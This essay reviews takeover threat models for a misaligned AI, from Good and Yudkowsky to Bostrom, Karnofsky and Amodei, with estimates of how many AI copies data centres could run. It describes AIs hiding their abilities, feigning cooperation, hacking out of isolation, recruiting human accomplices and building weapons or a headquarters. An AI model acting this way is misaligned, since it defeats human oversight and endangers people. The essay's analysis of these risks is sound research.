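# How a misaligned AI running in a data centre could physically harm humanity

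## What the scenario assumes, and why weights alone are harmless

Some AI researchers think that a highly capable AI with goals of its own could one day injure people, take control of the future away from them, or kill them in very large numbers. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing. The obvious objection, that a computer program has no arms or legs, is also old. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post on the internet forum LessWrong, imagines an AI that has the goal of disempowering and then killing humanity, but is "currently just a big bunch of matrices on some supercomputer". The question is how such an AI could physically harm anyone.

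The writer answered with a story in which the AI gains control of the AI companies and then of an automated economy. A reader objected that no such thing follows from "the mere existence somewhere of a set of numbers on a computer". The reader thought the danger lay in equipment such as robot factories, armed drones and virus laboratories, which people could keep under their control. The reader was right that the numbers alone are harmless, but it is much harder to say whether people would keep control of the equipment. That depends on what happens once a computer starts running the model those numbers define.

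### From a stored file to an agent

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers set the weights by training, in which an algorithm works through an enormous collection of examples and adjusts the weights after each error. For a leading model, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Training produces a file of weights, which does nothing while it is stored on a disk and cannot start itself.

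To run the model, a computer loads the weights into its chips and converts the input text into lists of numbers. In the simplest kind of layer, the chips multiply a list *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, apply a simple function *f*, and pass the result, *f*(*Wx*), to the next layer. Real models have more parts than this, but most of the computation is matrix multiplication, hence the phrase "bunch of matrices". The last layer produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the input and repeats the process. Each running instance of the model is a copy, and many copies can run from the same weights at once if there are enough chips. If the electricity is cut, the copies stop running, but the file of weights remains.

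So far the model only produces text. To let it act, developers write ordinary software around it, called scaffolding. The scaffolding scans the model's output for commands in an agreed format, such as a request to open a web page or run a piece of code. It carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. A model connected to tools in this way, so that it can take many steps towards a goal, is called an agent. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observed that the language models of the time had little or no agency of their own, but that a program named Auto-GPT had already shown how to turn one into a goal-driven system. Agents have since become common commercial products.

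What an agent can do therefore depends on its connections as well as its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between an AI's access (such as an internet connection), its permissions (such as authority to make payments or open accounts), and the importance of the systems it interacts with. A model deployed as a customer-service chatbot has no way to create new computing resources, but the same model might if it had access to a cloud computing platform.

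Software can also reach machinery through a network, and did so before capable language models existed. Stuxnet, the computer worm in the forum post's title, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the technicians false readings. It could do this damage only because computers controlled the centrifuges.

The remaining way for an AI to cause physical harm is through people. Bengio thought that an AI without a robotic body could "wreak havoc" by manipulating human minds. People can also turn an AI's text into physical events without believing anything false, as when an engineer builds from its design or a contractor does a paid job for a client met only by email.

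### What kind of AI the question assumes

The forum post assumes a "superhuman AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Writers use the term loosely, sometimes for an ability to learn and sometimes for an ability to perform. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoids the term and describes dangerous systems by three properties instead.

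*Advanced capability* means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It does not have to excel at all of them, so a system well short of AGI could qualify.

*Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is a planner by this definition. Writing a business plan on request does not by itself make a chatbot a planner, because the chatbot has not chosen the plan to advance an objective.

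*Strategic awareness* is an AI's ability to model its own situation and how gaining or losing power would affect its goals. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the system could say, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use those answers in its plans. AlphaGo fails because it models only the game board. Strategic awareness is easy to confuse with situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition in its argument for risk from power-seeking AI. Situational awareness means that a system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in real use. A model might recognise that it is being tested without understanding how power would affect its goals.

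The properties matter in combination because money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. A system that plans and recognises this has a reason to seek them, whatever its final goal. It need not be conscious or hate people. In Carlsmith's account, it could harm people simply because they compete with it for resources or threaten its objectives.

The scenario also assumes that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. This is different from being bad at its job. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has the right goal but lacks competence. Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who gives a poor presentation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small laboratory case in which researchers trained a game-playing agent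 to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and competently made its way to the old spot, which nobody wanted it to do.

The misalignment in the coin experiment is far milder than that of an AI that plots against humanity. The supercomputer scenario assumes severe misalignment in order to examine what would follow. Many experts do not accept that assumption. Some expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction plausible. Carlsmith, who put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and later at more than 10%, treated the difficulty of avoiding misalignment as one of six premises. Evidence that an AI *could* do physical harm does not support that premise.

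### Four outcomes that writers run together

"Harm to humanity" covers at least four things. Injury is physical harm to particular people, including a small number of deaths. Mass casualties are deaths or injuries in the thousands or millions. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. Extinction is the death of every human being. The literature does not always distinguish between them. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as an example of disempowerment, in the phrase "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction". Extinction would end humanity's control over its future, but people could also lose that control and survive, so an argument for disempowerment does not by itself show that everyone will die.

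If a medical chatbot recommended the wrong dose of a drug and poisoned a patient, the case would show that text can injure someone through a person who trusts it. It would be poor evidence about mass casualties, because a pharmacist may notice the next bad dose, and the developer can correct the fault once it becomes known, without resistance from the chatbot. Carlsmith makes a similar point about nuclear contamination, which spreads and is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. A power-seeking AI would be trying to spread, so ordinary malfunctions are weak evidence for or against the danger it would pose.

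Humans can stay in control even after mass casualties. The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed tens of thousands of people, but humans still decided Japan's future, first under an occupying army and then through Japanese governments. Bengio notes that a single nuclear bomb has disastrous but local effects. An AI that could cause destruction on that scale would be extremely dangerous but still far from ruling anyone.

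The usual example of disempowerment without extinction is the chimpanzee. No single person or institution rules the world, yet human decisions settle what happens to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees still exist, though *Stuxnet, not Skynet* puts their population loss at 80% in about a century. Disempowerment may not require an attack. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people voluntarily handing AI systems more and more power until the systems control the future. The same essay adds that humans would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

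### The five links

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that would help or limit an AI in a contest for power, including secrecy, hacking, money and human labour. Most of them fit into a chain of five links, roughly in the order an AI that starts as a file would need them. The last link draws on a worry LessWrong readers raised about the forum post.

The chain begins with **running copies** of the AI, which need chips and electricity to do anything. Bengio estimated that a cluster of 10,000 chips, of the kind that trained leading language models at the time, draws on the order of a million watts, while a human brain uses about 12. At the start, the AI's makers supply the chips and electricity and can withdraw them.

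The scenario also assumes **access beyond the host** (the computers on which the AI's makers run it). An AI might already have an internet connection, or gain one by breaking through security. Researchers use the term autonomous replication for an AI's ability to set up and pay for copies of itself on other computers without human help. Carlsmith points out that copies on an unknown number of machines could be very hard to eradicate, but also that whether an AI is skilled enough at hacking depends on the defences in place at the time.

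**Money and helpers** let an AI do things its own tools cannot. It could get money by stealing, investing or selling services, and recruit people by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them. How far this would go depends a good deal on the AI's starting position and on how closely banks and governments are watching.

An AI also needs **physical means of harm**. Carlsmith's list includes biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones and robots, and attacks on food, water or energy supplies. Some of these already exist, and an AI would only need to take control of them. Others require laboratories or factories, which take time to build and are hard to hide.

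The last step in the chain is **upkeep without people**. Data centres depend on power stations, spare parts and repair crews, and a single factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars. AI systems would be self-sufficient once they could maintain their power supply, make chips and carry out repairs without human workers. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* calls automating the economy, rather than killing people, the hard part of the plan. One reader of the post thought the task was smaller than it sounds, because an AI could ignore food, films and medicine and automate only computers, transport, mining and weapons.

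A gap in an AI's abilities or resources protects people from some outcomes more than others. Only losing all its running copies would stop everything an AI might do next, and even that would not recall a weapon already in use. An AI that cannot get beyond its host could still influence the world through managers who trust its advice. One without money or helpers could still cause injuries, perhaps mass casualties, if its operator had already connected it to a power grid. An AI with no weapons might disempower people peacefully. Carlsmith thinks its main route to power could be selling goods and services that people want.

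A misaligned AI that depends on human workers for its upkeep could still harm humanity. If its goals require it to keep running, killing those workers would defeat its own purpose, and with enough strategic awareness it would wait until it no longer needed them. But it could still disempower people while keeping them alive to run the power stations. Dependence on workers also would not restrain an AI that miscalculates, or one whose goal does not require its own survival. Such an AI could in principle cause mass casualties or even extinction, then shut down when the electricity failed.

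## 1965 to 2019: superintelligence that invents its own weapons

For decades, the usual answer to the objection that a computer has no arms or legs was that a sufficiently intelligent machine would invent its own ways to act in the physical world. It could design a replacement for the economy instead of waiting for people to automate the existing one. The writers who developed this answer wrote much more about intelligence than about factories or power stations.

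### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The first step in the argument came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Turing had similarly guessed in a 1951 lecture that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the lecture in a timeline of early ideas.

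Good was mostly hopeful. He wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote this second claim often leave out the condition about control.

The 1965 argument does not give the machine a body, but Good (1962) had already considered robot bodies in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He expected advanced machines to design robots so efficient that they caused unemployment. People would give the robots orders, but the thinking would probably happen inside the main machines, which would stay in constant contact with the robots. This is close to the supercomputer scenario, except that people are still in charge. Good guessed that all of this would happen by 1978.

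An editor of the volume added a note at the end of the essay, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the same doubt applies to weapons. An intelligence explosion would make a machine better at thinking, but an invention may be held up by something else.

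### Yudkowsky's week

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain how intelligence could turn into physical power. He thought the word "intelligence" misleads people because it makes them think of Einstein, when they should think of what separates humans from mice. He also objected to the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun, because human intelligence invented guns.

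To show how progress could be slow for years and then suddenly fast, Yudkowsky compared AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission in a reactor sets off an average of *k* further fissions. If *k* is 0.9994, a chain that starts with one fission dies out after about 1,700 in total, because 1 + *k* + *k*² + … adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006. About 1,200 generations of fission passed every two minutes, and 1.0006¹²⁰⁰ is about 2, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. The physicists had steadily added layers of uranium and graphite, but the reaction could not sustain itself until *k* passed 1.

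Yudkowsky suggested that AI might cross a similar threshold, when the average number of further improvements each self-improvement leads to rises from slightly below one to slightly above one. The analogy explains well how a sudden takeoff could happen, but it is weak evidence that one will. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer would bring the reactor to the threshold, but nobody had a comparable calculation for AI. *k* could also fall again as the easier improvements ran out.

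Speed was the other part of the argument. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and Yudkowsky thought it physically possible for an artificial brain to run a million times faster than ours. A human mind at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and more than 19,000 years in a week. To explain why such a mind would not keep relying on slow human hands, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box that could affect the outside world only through mechanical arms moving a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. He thought the people inside would put all their creativity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms. They would be looking for what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the world on a large scale and at high speed.

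His leading candidate was molecular manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology in which tiny machines would assemble products molecule by molecule. The engineer Eric Drexler had developed the idea in the 1980s, and in 1992 he published an analysis of manipulators that would each complete more than a million operations a second. One such manipulator can do very little, so the proposal depends on machines that build more machines. If each machine copied itself once an hour, an arbitrary rate, one machine would become about a trillion in 40 hours, as long as energy and raw materials lasted.

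Yudkowsky imagined an AI building advanced molecular machines in about a week. It would learn to design proteins for particular jobs, and have outside laboratories and one paid or deceived person do the manual work. This would produce a crude molecular device, which would help make a better one, and so on. He said he had made the story up, and warned that each added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often judge it more probable. He argued that an AI with the equivalent of thousands of years to think would find a better route than he could.

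If it did, Yudkowsky thought, the AI could rearrange matter to suit its goal without needing robot armies or blackmail. People would die because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

The early part of the story looks more plausible now than it did in 2008. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold program, which was nowhere near superintelligent, could accurately predict the shapes of many proteins. The later part is much more doubtful. A few years before Yudkowsky's chapter, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley had argued that no mechanical fingers could pick up and place individual atoms with the necessary control. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already use molecular machines to build proteins. Cells show that some kind of molecular manufacturing is possible, but they work slowly and make a limited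 range of products, while the scenario needs machines that can make almost anything quickly.

### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument less dependent on any one story by describing six skills, called cognitive superpowers, that an AI could use to take control of the world. Together, these skills cover every step from being a stored file to holding lasting power.

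| Superpower | What an AI could do with it | Links it could supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent and gain the other skills | All, indirectly |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals against intelligent opposition | All, indirectly |
| Social manipulation | Talk its keepers into releasing it, recruit supporters, sway governments | Access, helpers |
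| Hacking | Take over computers, money, infrastructure and military robots | Running copies, access, money, physical means |
| Technology research | Create weapons and surveillance systems | Physical means, upkeep |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware | Running copies, money and helpers |

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading guide by the researcher Katja Grace, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower would therefore be better at hacking than all the world's security experts together, so its escape is hardly surprising. It is harder to say whether any AI will reach that level, and Bostrom's answer relies on Good's explosion. An AI that was good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five skills as it needed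 them.

An AI or a group has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage* if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for complete world domination. The United States may have had one, or been able to get one, between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not take over the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be less restrained. Conquest by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable losses, whereas a large enough technological lead could allow a takeover with few losses to the AI. Human conspirators also have to worry about betrayal by each other, which a single unified AI would not.

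### The four phases of a takeover

Bostrom's scenario starts with a **pre-criticality phase**, in which researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but still depends on their help. The only assumptions at this stage are that such an AI is possible and that somebody builds it.

The **recursive self-improvement phase** begins when the AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. It ends when the AI is strongly superintelligent and has all six superpowers. This can happen quickly only if improvements keep leading to further improvements and the AI has enough computing power. Bostrom acknowledged that the first AI to reach human level might need a supercomputer that would be expensive to enlarge, which is one reason he did not rule out a slow takeoff.

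During the **covert preparation phase**, the AI makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and pretends to be cooperative. If its makers have cut it off from the internet, it persuades them to connect it or hacks its way out. It then gets money and more computing power, and acts on the physical world through automated laboratories, hired services or human accomplices. This phase assumes that the AI is misaligned and that nobody notices what it is doing in time to stop it.

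The AI stops hiding in the **overt implementation phase**. It might first kill everyone with a weapon it designed and secretly distributed. The weapon would have to work globally on the first attempt, since a large test would alert people. Alternatively, an AI that was sure nobody could stop it might ignore people and cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, and humanity would die from the loss of its habitat. This second scenario assumes that the AI can build all this without human workers.

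Bostrom briefly mentioned ways to gain power without inventing a weapon, such as hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets or hacking into existing weapons. He thought these methods might be unnecessarily slow. In 2023, when sceptics asked for a concrete scenario, several writers argued that ordinary weapons would be enough.

### Where new technology fills the gaps

Money and helpers are the best supported of the five links in these accounts. Bostrom pointed out that people on the internet talk strangers into following simple instructions every day, and that a single helper might be enough. The case for access beyond the host is also reasonable, because human hackers already break into networks, though the AI's makers might watch it far more closely than most companies watch their computers. Neither author wrote much about how the AI keeps its copies running at the start,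 since its makers do that for it.

These scenarios relied on new technology both to harm people physically and to maintain the AI without them. Molecular manufacturing would do both. Bostrom (2009) thought it might lead to weapons that dwarf thermonuclear bombs, and the same machines could build power stations, chips and spare parts. There would then be no period in which killing people left the AI without maintenance. Without molecular manufacturing, or something equally fast and versatile, even a brilliant AI with plenty of money would have to find a way to kill people with existing technology and then keep its data centres going without them.

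Bostrom did not think the argument depended on this technology. He wrote that a superintelligence's power lies in "its brain, not its hands", and that any plan a human can describe sets only a lower limit on what it could do. That is a good reason not to feel safe just because one plan has a flaw, but it does not establish that a fast route exists, since more intelligence cannot make a physically impossible route work.

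Grace's guide quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether more intelligence would bring more power. Bostrom had stressed how much power humans gained from a fairly small increase in brain size. Davis answered that the much larger increase in the animals that came before humans had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. One of Grace's readers added that humans 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to a modern person's, and that accumulated knowledge had made the difference. Another replied that early humans had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Both readers have a point, but an AI would start with most of humanity's written knowledge, so the time people needed to accumulate it is a poor guide to how long an AI would take to gain power.

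### Hanson: why would one AI get so far ahead?

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world. He and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts in 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion.

Hanson expected the economy as a whole to speed up, without one project getting far ahead of the rest. By his estimates, which Bostrom cites, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. In his view, a capable mind depends on many modest tools and pieces of knowledge, which different groups discover at different times, so groups that trade and copy one another's improvements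 will usually outpace a group working alone. An AI that wanted to build a secret weapon would therefore face other AIs of similar ability, some of them working for the police and the military.

Yudkowsky replied that economic history has no example of an inventor who can redesign their own mind. He had noted in 2008 that chimpanzees were only slightly behind humans in evolutionary terms, yet humans ended up with all the advanced technology.

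Bostrom conceded that imitation helps those who are behind, but argued that a modest lead could still be decisive. He looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including nuclear bombs and satellites, and found that the second country was between one month and five years behind the first. He then imagined two AI projects, one six months ahead of the other. Each takes nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence 12 months after human level, three months before its rival's AI starts to drive most of its own improvement.

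The result depends heavily on those durations. If the same course took ten years, with the stages in the same proportion, a rival six months behind would enter the period of rapid growth two years before the leader finished. Hanson's objection is therefore strong unless the takeoff is fast, and neither side could show how fast it would be.

Even a slow, shared takeoff might not protect people, because the AIs could share their gains with each other and leave humans out. Yudkowsky's chapter briefly considers an "AI tribe" that comes to dominate the world economically. He thought a single AI that stopped at the level of a human genius would be little more dangerous than a hostile human genius. In 2021 and 2022, other writers argued that human-level AI would be dangerous enough if there were a great many copies of it.

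### Drexler: services instead of an agent

Drexler's molecular machines played a large part in the story, but he rejected its picture of AI. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that people had first imagined advanced AI when real systems were rudimentary, and had drawn on their ideas about human thinking. He wanted to start from the systems engineers were actually building. He published a long report with the same title in 2019.

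The report describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and computing power. AI development can be divided up the same way, with one service proposing designs, another training them and a third testing the results, while people decide what to use. AI could then improve very quickly and outperform people at every task without any single system having its own goals for the world.

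This would interrupt Bostrom's scenario at the covert preparation phase. A service that designs molecules has no reason to deceive its makers or hire an accomplice, because its task ends when it delivers the design. People could also use other services to check its work and to build defences.

Critics answered that customers would want agents. A company that splits every project into bounded tasks and checks each result will be slower than one that hands the whole project to an AI, so competition pushes companies towards systems with longer tasks and wider permissions. A collection of services might also behave like an agent once someone connected them and gave them a common goal. Drexler accepted that people could build such agents, but expected powerful AI services to be available for defence by then.

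The spread of commercial agents has shown that the critics were right about demand for agents. Drexler's argument that highly capable AI *need not* be a single agent with long-term goals still holds, but it is less reassuring when companies choose to build agents anyway. How much protection remains depends on whether the defensive services are ready before an agent misuses its access.

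## 2021 to 2022: the argument from numbers

The arguments of Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all relied on an AI far cleverer than any person. By 2022 some writers thought the argument did not need one. If each copy of a model is about as able as a skilled professional, a company that runs millions of copies in effect gains an enormous workforce overnight, and the danger could come from the size of that workforce.

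Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He left the question of why AIs would attack for later essays. He asked readers who doubted that software could be dangerous without bodies to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thought such a population should worry us, and that a similar number of AIs should too.

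### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Karnofsky took his figures from a report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much computing a human-level AI might need by comparing the AI with biological quantities such as the activity of the brain. Karnofsky assumed that one such system, able to do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, would arrive around 2036. He also assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second.

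If the developer spends another 10³⁰ operations on running copies after training, and each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total running time is 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. The developer could therefore run about 317 million copies for one year each.

Karnofsky rounded the 317 million copies to "several hundred million". He wrote that this was more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the United States armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. If anything, the last comparison understates the copies' labour, because they can run continuously. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 317 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion people.

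He expected the number of copies to grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

The starting number is so large because training an AI takes vastly more computing than running it. If someone found a way to train a human-level AI with less computing, the developer would need fewer chips for training and so would have fewer to run it on. Karnofsky noted that a later arrival date, with a more expensive training run, would make his figure larger.

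The table varies the two inputs. Cotra's central estimate of the computing needed to run a copy was ten times Karnofsky's figure, and her central forecast of the computing available for training in 2036 was a tenth of his. The last two rows use the training run of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and listed it as the largest known.

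| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |

The estimated number of AI copies is proportional to the compute used for training and inversely proportional to the compute needed to run each copy, so a tenfold error in either figure changes the estimate tenfold. In 2022, nobody knew either figure to within a factor of ten.

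The number of copies also depends on the length of the training run, which the calculation leaves out. If training takes *F* operations spread over *T* seconds, and a copy needs *r* operations per second, the same chips can run *F*/(*rT*) copies at once. With Karnofsky's inputs, a one-year training run implies 317 million simultaneous copies. A three-month run would need four times as many chips, which could run about 1.3 billion copies. Both figures assume that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, but they are usually less efficient at running it.

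### How many copies could run in 2026

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) used a more direct way to count, starting from the chips that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to run its models. Epoch estimated that these chips were equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison, and could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100–600 billion operations for each token (fragment of text) it produced. A second estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, gave a similar daily output, and Epoch settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day.

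The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal a person's working day. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that measure, OpenAI had about 80 million digital workers. But tests by the evaluation group METR found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that took a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

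A comparison like Cotra's gives a very different answer. If a human brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips had the computing power of only about 100,000 brains. Present models evidently do useful work with far less computing than this estimate of the brain would suggest, at least on the tasks they can do.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity to run agents had also grown 4.6-fold, it would have risen from 7 million workers to about 32 million.

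The scenario concerns a single supercomputer, though. The largest by electrical power is a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put it at about 1,037 megawatts in November, ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, which Epoch AI (2026) estimated at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is a little over three times the number used for the estimate of 7 million workers. If all of Colossus 2 ran copies of GPT-5 as efficiently as OpenAI did, it could supply about 22 million workers. The 90% range, scaled the same way, is about 1 million to more than 900 million.

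A cruder method gives a lower figure of the same order of magnitude. In the newsletter post *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimated that one H100 does about an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, one chip running all day would replace six people on eight-hour shifts, and Colossus 2 would replace 9 million.

These figures are for human-sized workloads. The number of copies running at any moment could be higher or lower, because an operator can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many coding agents a system can run at once while each produces at least 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. The 19 trillion tokens a day in Epoch's estimate would be enough to run about 11 million copies at the lowest speed or 1.2 million at the highest. In practice the gap would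 be wider, because chips produce more text in total when each copy runs slowly.

No single site in 2026 could therefore run Karnofsky's several hundred million workers, unless the true figure lies near the top of Epoch's range. Colossus 2 draws about 43 watts for each of its 22 million hypothetical workers. At that rate, 300 million workers would need about 13 gigawatts, almost six times the planned capacity of the largest data centre that Epoch tracks, which Microsoft expects to finish in 2028. Karnofsky also suggested that AIs could keep a huge population in a small space, perhaps underground. With today's chips, this is plausible for a million workers, who would need about 43 megawatts, but not for hundreds of millions.

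The limit may not last. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page summarises a September 2026 report which found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the same money would pay for about 13 times as many copies of an equally capable model a year later. Developers tend to spend such savings on more capable models, so the number of copies of the best model grows more slowly.

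### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known recent version of the idea in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He defined "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027.

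The figure of 50 million was an illustration, though it is close to the 2026 estimates. The important difference is that Epoch counted workers at the level of GPT-5, whereas each member of Amodei's country is more capable than any living statesman or technologist. His version therefore also relies partly on the older argument from superior intelligence. Karnofsky's is more cautious because it requires only human-level ability.

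Amodei thought that such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He described the AIs' lack of bodies as the best possible counterargument and gave two answers. The AIs could take control of existing robotic equipment, such as self-driving cars, and speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. They also might not need a physical presence, since people already do much on behalf of people they have never met.

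Each answer explains part of how the AIs could act in the physical world. Hijacked cars could injure people immediately, but repairing a power station would require something like a robot fleet, which would take time to build. The AIs could start working through people immediately and continue for as long as those people cooperated. The essay does not work out how long the AIs would depend on them.

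### What extra workers cannot speed up

Karnofsky's comparison of AI copies with the US armed forces is misleading in one respect, because soldiers come with bodies, weapons and bases that the copies lack. The copies would have to do some kind of work to turn their numbers into power, and some work does not go faster with more workers.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speedup from adding workers to a job. If a fraction *s* of the job has to happen in sequence and *N* workers can share the rest, they finish it 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast as one worker would. For a project that would take one worker ten years, including one year of work that must happen in order, *s* is 0.1. Ten workers finish it about five times as fast as one, a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast, and fifty million still need a year.

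Copies that think ten times faster would cut that year to about five weeks if it consists of reasoning in which each step builds on the last, but they would save almost no time if it consists of waiting for cells to grow or for metal to fatigue. Amodei allows for this in his definition, noting that the response time of the physical world may limit the AI. Carlsmith similarly pointed out that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments.

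A large workforce could avoid some of these delays by running many experiments at once, if it had enough laboratories, or by using simulations to choose the few worth running, if the simulations were reliable. The argument from numbers is therefore strongest for software, hacking, finance and persuasion, which need little equipment, and weaker for inventing weapons or building factories.

In Karnofsky's story, the AIs mostly start with easier work. They make money, for instance by trading, and recruit human allies to rent property for them. The property becomes what he called an "AI headquarters", where they can run servers, build military equipment and do research without anyone shutting them down. He acknowledged that people could try to unplug the AIs, and thought this would make things harder for them, but not hard enough to be much comfort. Once the headquarters was strong enough, governments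 might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

The later steps are again subject to physical delays. The essay mentions factories and manufacturing robots but does not estimate how many the AIs would need, or explain who would mine the metal and maintain the power lines. It makes it more plausible that AIs could get money and helpers, but adds little to what Bostrom wrote about upkeep without people.

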